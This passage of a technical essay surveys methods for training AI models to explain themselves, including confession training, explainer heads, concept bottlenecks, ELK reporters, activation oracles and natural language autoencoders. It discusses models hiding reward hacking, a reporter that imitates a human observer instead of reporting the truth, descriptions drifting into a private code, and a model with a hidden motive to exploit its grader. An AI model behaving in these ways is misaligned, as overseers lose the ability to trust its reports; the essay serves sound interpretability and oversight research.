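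Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and receives the full reward for passing. If it lost that reward by admitting that it cheated, training would encourage it to deny cheating. If training instead rewards the answer and the confession separately, the model keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for confessing honestly. This removes one reason to hide the cheating, though it doesn't discourage the cheating itself.

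The separation should also work in the other direction. If the confession's reward counted towards the answer too, training could favour answers that are easy to confess honestly, such as those with nothing to confess. That might be welcome, but it would again change the behaviour to fit the report. With complete separation, a basic update would be proportional to:

A₁ · ∇ log p(answer | prompt) + A₂ · ∇ log p(confession | prompt, answer)

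A₁ measures how much better than average the answer scored on its reward, and A₂ measures the same for the confession on its own reward. ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the trainable weights. The confession's reward appears only in the second term, so it doesn't directly make any particular answer more likely.

But both terms still change the same weights. For a small step, the second term changes the answer's log-probability by approximately the step size times A₂ times the dot product of the two gradients, which is found by multiplying the two derivatives for each weight and adding up these products. The dot product is zero only if the answer and the confession depend on entirely different weights or if these products happen to cancel.

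The same calculation explains the change in the two-weight network. At the start, the derivatives with respect to v and w are 1 and 0.5 for the report, and 0 and 2 for the answer. The dot product of these two pairs is 1. Multiplying this by the step size of 0.4 and the report's error of 0.5 gives 0.2, which is exactly how far the answer moved when only the report was in the loss.

If reinforcement learning on the answers continues at the same time, it will tend to correct any change that lowers their reward, but it won't correct changes that don't affect the reward. For example, if the confession training made the model less likely to follow a hint that pointed to the right answer, the model might give the same answer for different reasons and get the same reward.

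Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5-Thinking in this way and tested it on hallucination, instruction following, scheming and reward hacking. When the model lied or left out its shortcomings in an answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and its confessions became modestly more honest with training. That improvement concerns only the confessions. To find out whether the answers changed too, researchers have to compare the model's behaviour on the same prompts before and after confession training, because a model that cheats less also has less to confess.

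## Explanations from a separate output head

Confession training uses the same weights to produce the answer and the explanation, while an explainer head adds weights used only for the explanation. The network has a shared *body*, which turns the input into internal activations, and two heads that read those activations. On the hint question, the answer head outputs A and the explainer head outputs "would change to B". Whether this design keeps explanation training from changing the answers depends on which training objectives update the body.

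### Three ways to train the heads

The simplest method trains the whole network on the sum of an answer loss and an explanation loss. Backpropagation carries the explanation loss through the explainer head into the body, so learning to explain can change the answers, as it did in the two-weight network.

A developer can prevent this by putting a *stop-gradient* between the body and the explainer head. This operation passes the activations forward unchanged but treats them as constants during backpropagation. The explanation loss then changes only the explainer head, and the body develops as it would have without one. Alternatively, the developer can train the body and the answer head first, freeze both, and then add an explainer head.

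| | What changes the body | What changes the explainer head | Model the explanations should describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads trained together | Both losses | Explanation loss | The model that both losses produce |
| Gradient blocked | Answer loss | Explanation loss | The model as it learns to answer, if the labels keep up |
| Head added afterwards | Nothing | Explanation loss | The finished model |

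With a stop-gradient, the labels can still go out of date, because the model keeps changing as it learns to answer. A head added to a finished model avoids this. The original and current models then give the same answers, so the behavioural match is 100% and the Self and Orig scores are always equal.

### Concept bottleneck models

The best measurements of these choices come from image models. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that predict named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, then predict the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. The concepts serve as the explanation and, unlike the output of an explainer head, are used to compute the answer.

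Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways:

- *Independent*: each stage learns separately, and the answer stage learns from the true concepts.
- *Sequential*: the concept stage learns first, and the answer stage then learns from its predictions.
- *Joint*: both stages learn together, so the answer loss can also change the concepts.

They compared these with a standard network trained without concept labels. After training it, they fitted linear *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict the concepts from its activations, much like an explainer head added afterwards. They also trained a *multitask* network, which predicts the concepts as a side output, similar to two heads trained together.

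The X-ray task has ten concepts and grades from 0 to 3, and the bird task has 112 concepts and 200 species. The X-ray figures below are root mean square errors, and the bird figures are percentages of wrong predictions.

| | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
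| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard, with probes | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On X-rays, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy. On bird photographs, training the concept layer without the answer loss led to about four more errors per hundred images than joint training. In a simulated cooking task, however, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that agents earned about the same reward with or without a stop-gradient shielding their concepts from the main task.

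The multitask network made fewer errors on birds than the standard one, so training a side output changed the network's answers, in this case for the better.

The probes were much less accurate than the built-in concepts. But the labels record whether the X-ray shows a bone spur, not whether the network represents one. If the finished network never learned to represent bone spurs, a faithful explainer would have to report that, and would score badly against these labels.

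A concept layer also lets users test an explanation by editing it. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted X-ray concepts with their true values, the grade error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Editing the multitask network's concepts would not change its answer, because the answer doesn't depend on them.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Joint training lets the answer loss change what the concepts mean. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, retrained the X-ray models with a single concept at a time. With only the tenth concept, a predictor that received the true value had an error of 0.80, and the independent model had an error of 0.79. The joint model's error was 0.44, nearly as low as the 0.42 it had with all ten concepts. Its one concept must have carried a good deal of information about the grade that isn't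 in the concept's label, an effect researchers call *leakage*.

Separate training reduces leakage but doesn't always remove it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives using only images of other digits, so the correct concept labels were always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using just the first network's two outputs. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The outputs were probabilities, and small differences in how much a digit resembled a four or a five carried information about whether it was odd or even.

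Rounding each concept to yes or no removes those small differences. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such concepts as free of leakage if they are also trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal more about the data than one might expect.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. One design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the answer directly from the image instead of using its concepts.

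### Concept layers in language models

Researchers have only recently applied this idea to language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended it to text generation and to classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds a layer to an already trained model. The layer projects the model's activations onto named concepts and passes the result to the remaining layers. In a credit-approval example, a user can reduce the influence of the "Politics" concept before the model outputs a decision.

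Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a model with eight billion parameters that has had a concept layer since the start of its training. The developer's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, breaks down the score for each possible output word y as:

score(y) = sum over concepts c of φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a residual that belongs to no concept. Some concepts come from a library of over 33,000 named concepts, and the model learns others during training. If "medicine" contributes 6 to a word's score of 10, removing that contribution lowers the score to exactly 4.

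Guide Labs says that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer reduced performance by a roughly constant amount as training computation grew a thousandfold, and more of each prediction passed through the concepts in larger models. These are the developer's own measurements, but they suggest that a concept layer need not make a language model much worse.

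The breakdown is exact only for the last step, from the concepts to the word. It doesn't show how the layers below produced the concepts, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable. Guide Labs also acknowledges that a concept named "sports" could carry hidden information about gender, which would make the name misleading even though the arithmetic was still right. Unnamed information could also pass through the residual. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) makes this point about such bypasses in general.

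The concept losses shape Steerling from the beginning, so there is no earlier version that its explanations could get wrong. This approach suits a developer building a new model, but it doesn't work for explaining one that people already use.

### Information the answer doesn't use

A stop-gradient keeps the explanation loss from changing the answers, but it doesn't make the explanations faithful. The explainer head learns to use any activations that help it predict the labels, including ones that have no effect on the answer.

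Suppose hints mostly change the model's answers to hard questions, and the body represents how hard each question is. The explainer head could learn to output "would change" whenever a question looks hard, and it might be right 80% of the time. If the answer head doesn't use this difficulty signal, patching the signal would change the explanation but not the answer, a mismatch that the explainer head's accuracy alone would not show.

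A powerful head can also compute much of the explanation itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this with probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

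| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes seem equally good on the real task, but the large one can learn almost any labelling, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Making it smaller raised its selectivity and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit what a network memorises, didn't reliably help.

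However, low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe itself learned the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a different kind of probe learned random tags with 74% accuracy, even though another test had suggested that it could learn very little by itself. The model's activations may already contain the information used in the control task, such as each word's identity.

A control task should also let a probe use the shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real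 probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Researchers could test an explainer head for the hint question in the same way, by shuffling the labels among questions of equal difficulty. A head that relied only on difficulty would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. But even a highly selective head shows only that the information is present. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it to answer, as Guo and colleagues did when they compared a patch's effects on the answer and the explanation.

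### Translating the model or imitating the labeller

An explainer head may also learn to imitate whoever supplied its labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this problem through a thought experiment.

In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond. Its *predictor* forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. One plan would let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, so the camera would still appear to show the diamond. To forecast this image correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the theft. ARC therefore proposes adding a *reporter*, a second head that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

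People can label only the cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels perfectly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, so it answers "no" when the diamond is a fake. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers "yes" in the same case. Both have the same training loss, so nothing guarantees training will find the translator, and if the labels contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better.

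Harder training cases don't solve this in principle. One person could tamper with the camera to fool another and then label the results correctly. But the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful observer, who would still miss tampering that no human understands.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could pass this test by using that state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the video. Freezing the predictor doesn't help distinguish a human simulator from an honest reporter, because neither changes the predictor.

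ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case, and its argument doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. The danger also seems smaller for hint explanations, because their labels come from experiments on the model, not from someone's beliefs about it. Feature descriptions are more exposed to it, because an explainer that imitates an automatic labeller scores better than one that describes the feature correctly when the labeller is wrong, as it was about the feature active on "rather than".

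### Making the model use its own reports

Another approach makes the model's behaviour depend on its explanations. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, NeurIPS 2022) distinguishes two ways in which a report can be faithful. A report is *correlationally faithful* if the agent behaves as one would expect from it, and *causally faithful* if changing the report changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary explainer head can meet the first standard but not the second, because its output doesn't influence the agent.

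Their agent searches a simulated building for a duck with a particular tag, such as "dax". There are four ducks in four outer rooms, and the agent has to remember which duck is in which room. Between trials, there is a 10% chance that the tags are shuffled. The explainer head outputs the agent's estimate of which room each tag is in.

Feeding this report back into the agent wasn't enough. The agent's memory already contained the same information, so it could ignore the report, and causal faithfulness rose only slightly above chance. *Causal Self-Talk* (CST) removes the duplicate during some of the training. Normally, the agent computes its next memory from its new observation x, its last report z and its current memory m. CST replaces the current memory with m₀, the memory from the start of the episode:

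next memory = f(x, z, m₀)

The agent now has to rely on the report for what it had learned. Roy and colleagues tried three training goals. CST-RL rewards the agent for finding the right duck, CST-PD trains it to act as it would have with its memory intact, and CST-MR trains it to reconstruct the missing memory.

To test causal faithfulness, they gave the agent a false report that the duck was in a randomly chosen room and checked whether it went there. When the reports covered all four tags in a fixed format, all three versions of CST greatly increased causal faithfulness but left correlational faithfulness about the same. When the reports were sentences about a single tag, CST-RL still worked best, CST-PD had a moderate effect, and CST-MR either had no useful effect or interfered with learning the task.

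When the researchers shuffled the tags before every trial and gave the agent correct reports of where they were, it could also use these reports to find the right duck. An operator could therefore guide the agent by editing its reports.

Creating this causal link changes the agent, because its reports become inputs to its later decisions. CST-PD limits the change by training the agent to imitate its existing behaviour, much as the KL penalty does for language models. But a report can become faithful because the agent has learned to follow it, so its faithfulness doesn't show that it would have described the agent accurately before CST.

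The training labels add to this concern because they give the ducks' true locations rather than the agent's beliefs about them. The method is also harder to apply to more complex tasks, because Roy and colleagues had to reset the agent's memory to test a report, so the report had to contain everything the agent needed to know.

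## Explainers trained on a frozen copy

Causal Self-Talk makes an agent's reports faithful by changing the agent. A developer who wants to explain a model as it is can instead leave it unchanged and train a second model to describe it.

### How the training works

The second model usually starts as a copy of the first. Suppose researchers want it to predict what happens when they patch an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into the target's run on "Paris is the capital of". The training has four steps:

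1. They copy the target model and freeze one of the two copies.
2. They run the frozen copy, record the activation and carry out the patch to find the correct explanation.
3. They write a question that contains a placeholder token, give it to the other copy and insert the recorded activation in the placeholder's position.
4. They calculate the loss on the explanation and update only this second copy, which becomes the explainer.

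The explainer receives the recorded activation as a fixed list of numbers. Backpropagation ends there, so training the explainer can't change the target model.

When the two-weight network was trained without a penalty, its report became correct for the original network but too low for its own new answer. If a copy goes through the same training while the original stays frozen as the target, the report is correct because the original still answers 2. The copy's own answer drifts to 2.38, but nobody uses that answer.

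The target's behavioural match is therefore 100%, but the explanations may not describe the target. The explainer has its own answers, which training can shift, and introspective coupling could lead it to describe those answers instead of the target's.

Li and colleagues score their explainers only against the frozen target. That is the right test for this design, though it doesn't show how many of the errors arise because the explainer is describing itself instead of the target.

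### Describing features

In their main experiment on features, Li and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B as the target. They train explainers on descriptions of its SAE features and test them on 1,550 held-out features. A language model compares each new description with the catalogue's label and scores it from 0 to 100.

The paper also tests the explainers on full activations, which are whole residual-stream vectors instead of single features. None of the explainers had trained on these. Full activations have no labels, so the score is 100 times the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the real activity.

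| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Feature descriptions | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40.1 | 43.3 |

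The untrained method, called SelfIE, inserts the vector into an unmodified copy of the target and asks the copy to define the vector as if it were a word. The researchers try five strengths for each vector and keep the best result, which raises SelfIE's scores.

The explainer trained from a copy of the target describes features much better than the untrained method does. Its descriptions predict the features' activity slightly better than the catalogue's labels do, with simulator scores of 45.1 and 43.3 respectively. Training may have averaged out some of the errors in individual labels.

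On full activations, the trained copy of Llama scores only about six points higher than the untrained copy. Qwen3-8B scores far lower than the untrained copy, although it came within six points of the trained copy on features. Qwen seems to have learned to label the kind of vector it trained on, but not to read Llama's activations more generally.

The two sibling models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, describe the target's features about as well as the copy of the target does. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and similar training. The Instruct version is Llama-3.1-8B after further training to follow instructions, which changes a model's behaviour considerably. Evidently, an explainer can differ from its target by at least this much and still learn to describe the target's features if their activations remain similar, so the changes that explanation training causes in the explainer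 are less worrying. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also scored almost the same on features, at 76.2 and 76.0.

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also did better when its activations were easier to match to the target's. Its activation vectors are a different length, so it needs an additional layer to convert them. Training this layer in advance to line up the two models' activations raised the 70B model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

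An explainer's score depends on more than its similarity to the target. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a copy of the target scored 43.5 on features, while the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. Presumably the instruction-tuned version was better at producing the kind of description the task called for, and this outweighed the difference in activations.

The siblings' success does not show that one explainer can describe several targets accurately, because each sibling had trained on labels for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment didn't test whether an explainer trained to describe that model would make mistakes about the Instruct version.

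### Predicting patches and hints

In their patching and hint experiments, Li and colleagues use Qwen3-8B as the main target and count an explanation as correct only if it matches the label exactly. They repeat both experiments with Llama-3.1-8B as the target.

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
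| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

The copy of the target scores highest in every comparison. Li and colleagues call this *privileged access*, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. The advantage is largest for Qwen on hints, at 25 points. Llama explains itself better than Qwen explains it, so the results can't simply be due to Qwen being the better explainer.

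A further experiment makes the patching result harder to interpret. The researchers trained Qwen again, giving it the sentence, the token and the layers but not the patched activation. Its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still higher than Llama's score with the activation.

Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on reading the activation. The prompt lists the possible answers, and the explainer can probably learn how Qwen tends to respond when someone disturbs a given part of the sentence. A copy of Qwen would have an advantage at this even without seeing the patch. The experiment is evidence that a copy predicts its target well, but weaker evidence that it does so by examining the target's internal state.

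For hints, the explainer receives only the question and the hint, not an activation, so any information about the target has to come from the explainer's own weights. Those weights started as a copy of the target's, so the explainer may be able to work out what it would answer itself and report that, as in the simulation account of introspective coupling.

### Explainers that answer any question

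Li and colleagues need an experiment or an automated description for every label. Other methods use facts researchers already know about the text that produced an activation.

LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains an explainer to answer open-ended questions about activations. Its training data is synthetic conversations in which a system prompt tells the assistant how to behave, such as to talk like a pirate. The explainer receives a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" along with the target's activations from the conversation. The correct answer comes from the system prompt, so nobody has to run an experiment on the target to find it.

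Karvonen, Chua and colleagues expand this training to about a million examples in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They add yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also train the explainer to predict the words just before or after the point where they recorded the activation, which lets them use almost any text as training data.

Their explainer, which they call an activation oracle, is a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter. To insert a recorded activation v, they add it to the explainer's own activation h at a placeholder token:

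new activation = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length, so the formula scales v to the length of h before adding it. This lets the explainer accept activations from different layers, and even the difference between two models' activations, without separate adjustments.

Huang and colleagues (2025) developed predictive concept decoders, which restrict what the explainer can read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as passing the activation through a learned layer of concepts, only a few of which can be active at once. The explainer must base its answers on those concepts. This resembles a concept bottleneck model, except that the bottleneck is in the explainer and doesn't affect the target's answers.

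### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, dispense with questions and correct answers for most of the training. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models, which both start as copies of the target. The *verbalizer* receives an activation h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Its prediction is ĥ, and the loss is:

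loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the target model is a third copy that stays frozen throughout training. A description counts as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

The reconstructor learns through ordinary supervised training to predict the real activation from the description. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning because the loss can't be backpropagated through the words it samples. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training reinforces those with the smallest reconstruction error.

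Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the *fraction of variance explained*:

fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.7.

Starting from copies of the target didn't work well, because the verbalizer had never seen an activation in place of a token and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to summarize the features a language model would use to predict the next word. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The fraction explained is usually 0.3–0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

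The reconstruction loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers add a KL penalty to the verbalizer's training, which together with the warm start keeps its descriptions readable. Guo and colleagues use such a penalty to preserve the target's answers, which is unnecessary here because the target is frozen.

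To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether editing a description would affect the target. The target, Claude Opus 4.6, had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of an activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words such as "carrot", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its outputs to the target's activation. About half of the time, the couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". At least part of the description therefore corresponded to something the target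 used.

### False details and the warm start

The descriptions contain many false details. One description for the rabbit couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than statements about particular names or details. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. But the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during reinforcement learning, even as the reconstruction improved.

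Such errors are easy to detect when they concern the text, because a person can compare the description with the text. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

Other researchers later tested how much the final descriptions depend on Claude's summaries. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the summaries in the warm start. When every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed the sentence from the descriptions within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

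False summaries were much harder to remove. The researchers asked Claude to write untrue statements related to the text, and compared the result with an autoencoder that had a normal warm start.

| Warm start | Variance explained after the warm start | Variance explained at the end | True statements after the warm start | True statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
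| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although over 99% of the second one's statements were false. With normal summaries, reinforcement learning improved the reconstruction but made the descriptions less accurate. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true.

One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may give the reconstructor a good deal of information about the activation. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

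The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used in its own training for that model. Even the experiment's normal autoencoder made far fewer true statements than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. But the loss is the same for models of any size, and it rewards a false description whenever the reconstructor can use it.

### Where the correct answers come from

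All five methods freeze the target, but they differ in what they train and how they decide whether an explanation is correct.

| Method | What training changes | Source of the correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A copy of the target or another model | Experiments on the target, or automated feature descriptions |
| LatentQA | A copy of the target | The system prompt behind each conversation |
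| Activation oracles | An adapter on a copy of the target | System prompts, labelled datasets and nearby text |
| Predictive concept decoders | A layer of concepts and the explainer that reads it | Nearby text and questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoders | Two copies of the target | Claude's summaries at first, then the activation itself |

Only the patching and hint labels describe what the target does under an intervention. In the three question-answering methods, the labels mostly describe the text given to the target, so an explainer could learn to answer questions about that text correctly without learning how the target uses it.

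### When the explainer answers from its own knowledge

An explainer is a language model that has already learned many facts. If an activation reveals that the text was about the United States, the explainer can output that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the target has encoded that fact.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the LatentQA data, then had it answer factual questions from the activations of a frozen copy. The trained model was right 64% of the time on average. An untrained copy that saw the original text, but no activations, also scored 64%. With Ministral-8B, the untrained copy did better, scoring 68% compared with 61%.

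These questions can't show whether the explainer learned anything about the target beyond the text the target had read. The researchers trained a separate model to rebuild that text from the activations. When Llama answered from the rebuilt text alone, it did about as well as the explainer that read the activations on most of the questions.

They then fine-tuned the target, but not the explainer, on biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and so on. The explainer scored zero on all six attributes.

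In the opposite experiment, they trained the explainer, but not the target, on a similar set of invented facts. A faithful explainer should have failed because the target didn't know the answers, but this one was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. When both models had learned the facts, it was right 15–33% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so an explainer that knew the list could get some answers right by guessing. Even so, the explainer did no better overall when the target knew the facts.

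When the explainer starts as a copy of the target, the two models share most of their knowledge, so ordinary tests can miss this problem. Millicent Li and colleagues therefore suggest building tests from inputs that the explainer and the target would respond to differently.

The more varied training of activation oracles seems to help somewhat. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made their own version of the test, using invented people whose names gave no clue to the answers. Their oracles for open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained explainers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The target models were right over 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what the targets could say. But the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations, because the targets did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions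 of the questions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text reconstruction as a serious obstacle to evaluating these explainers. It also finds problems with the LatentQA data and with predicting nearby words as a training task. Its proposed improvements include using activations from several layers and positions, and using text that the target model wrote.

Natural language autoencoders avoid one part of the problem because they describe activations without being asked a leading question. Asking an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could also infer more than the activation contains.

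### When the target is trained further

Freezing keeps the target from changing only while the explainer is learning. Developers often update the model afterward, and the explainer may then describe a version that no one uses anymore.

How quickly this happens depends on what the explainer reads. In the two-weight network, an explainer that reports the recorded value of h stays correct if later training changes w, because h changes too. But the answer is 2h, so if later training raises the 2 to 2.4, the answer rises to 2.4 while h and the report stay at 1, and the report is now wrong. An explainer that reads an activation can reflect some changes in the layers before that activation, but not changes in the layers after it.

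The hint explainer that Li and colleagues trained is in a worse position because it reads only the question and the hint. If the target later learned to ignore hints, the explainer's input would stay the same, and it would keep giving the old explanation. If a feature's direction has rotated, someone has to find the new direction before asking a feature explainer about it.

Activation oracles have been tested most directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from the original model, then used it on fine-tuned versions without training the oracle further. One test used the invented biographies. Another used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On versions of Llama-3.3-70B that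 followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

The frozen original also helps show what fine-tuning changed. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent then used the oracle's answers to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject, such as risky financial advice. A specialised method that needed separate tuning for each task did about as well.

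These results suggest that an explainer can remain useful after its target changes. But the tests mainly cover what the fine-tuning added. To measure how much accuracy an explainer loses, researchers would also need to ask it the same ordinary questions about the target before and after fine-tuning. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also point out that their fine-tuned models changed in only a few ways, whereas a developer's normal training changes many things.

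For natural language autoencoders, the evidence is mostly informal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start theirs from an early stage of a Claude model's later training. They report that the autoencoders appear to transfer well to other versions of the same model, but say they did not study this carefully.

Their auditing experiment doesn't settle the question either. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, auditing agents discovered this motive in 12–15% of attempts when they had an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% when they didn't. But this autoencoder started from a copy of the altered model, not the original Haiku, so its weights already contained the altered model's knowledge. It may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on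 the activations.

The safest response to an update is to retrain the explainer, though the compute required varies considerably. Training an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B takes about ten hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. Reinforcement learning for an autoencoder on the larger Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s. For patching and hints, researchers also have to repeat the experiments to get new labels.

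When the target model changes, an explainer of its features may need only a small set of new labels. Li and colleagues trained an explainer from a copy of Llama, and with 0.8% of the feature labels it reached 71–89% of its final scores, depending on the test. That explainer was learning the task from scratch, so one that already describes an earlier version of the target might need even fewer new labels.

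### If the explainer itself goes into use

The other way to lose the guarantee is to release the explainer. Li and colleagues see it as an advantage that people could get explanations in an ordinary conversation instead of through a specialised tool. The simplest way to offer this would be to let users talk to the trained explainer. Its answers would then come from the changed weights, but it was trained to describe the frozen model.

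A score against the frozen target can't show whether the explainer also describes itself correctly, so the developer would have to calculate its Self score before releasing it.

To keep the guarantee, the developer has to use the original model for every ordinary prompt and the explainer only for questions about the original model. The user can still see a single conversation if the software sends each question to the right model. If the explainer reads activations, the software also has to record them while the original model is answering, or run that model again on the same text. Two full copies take roughly twice the memory of one. An activation oracle needs much less because its adapter can share the original model's main weights, as long as the software switches the adapter off whenever the original model is answering.

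## Adapters attached only to ask for an explanation

A removable adapter lets one set of weights serve as both target and explainer. The developer attaches the adapter to ask for an explanation and detaches it afterwards, so ordinary users always get the original model.

### What removing the adapter restores

LoRA adds the product BA to a weight matrix W. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, so the input (2, 1) comes out as (2, 1). The adapter consists of a row, A = (0.5, 0), and a column, B = (0, 1). A takes half of the first coordinate, 0.5 × 2 = 1, and B adds the result to the second:

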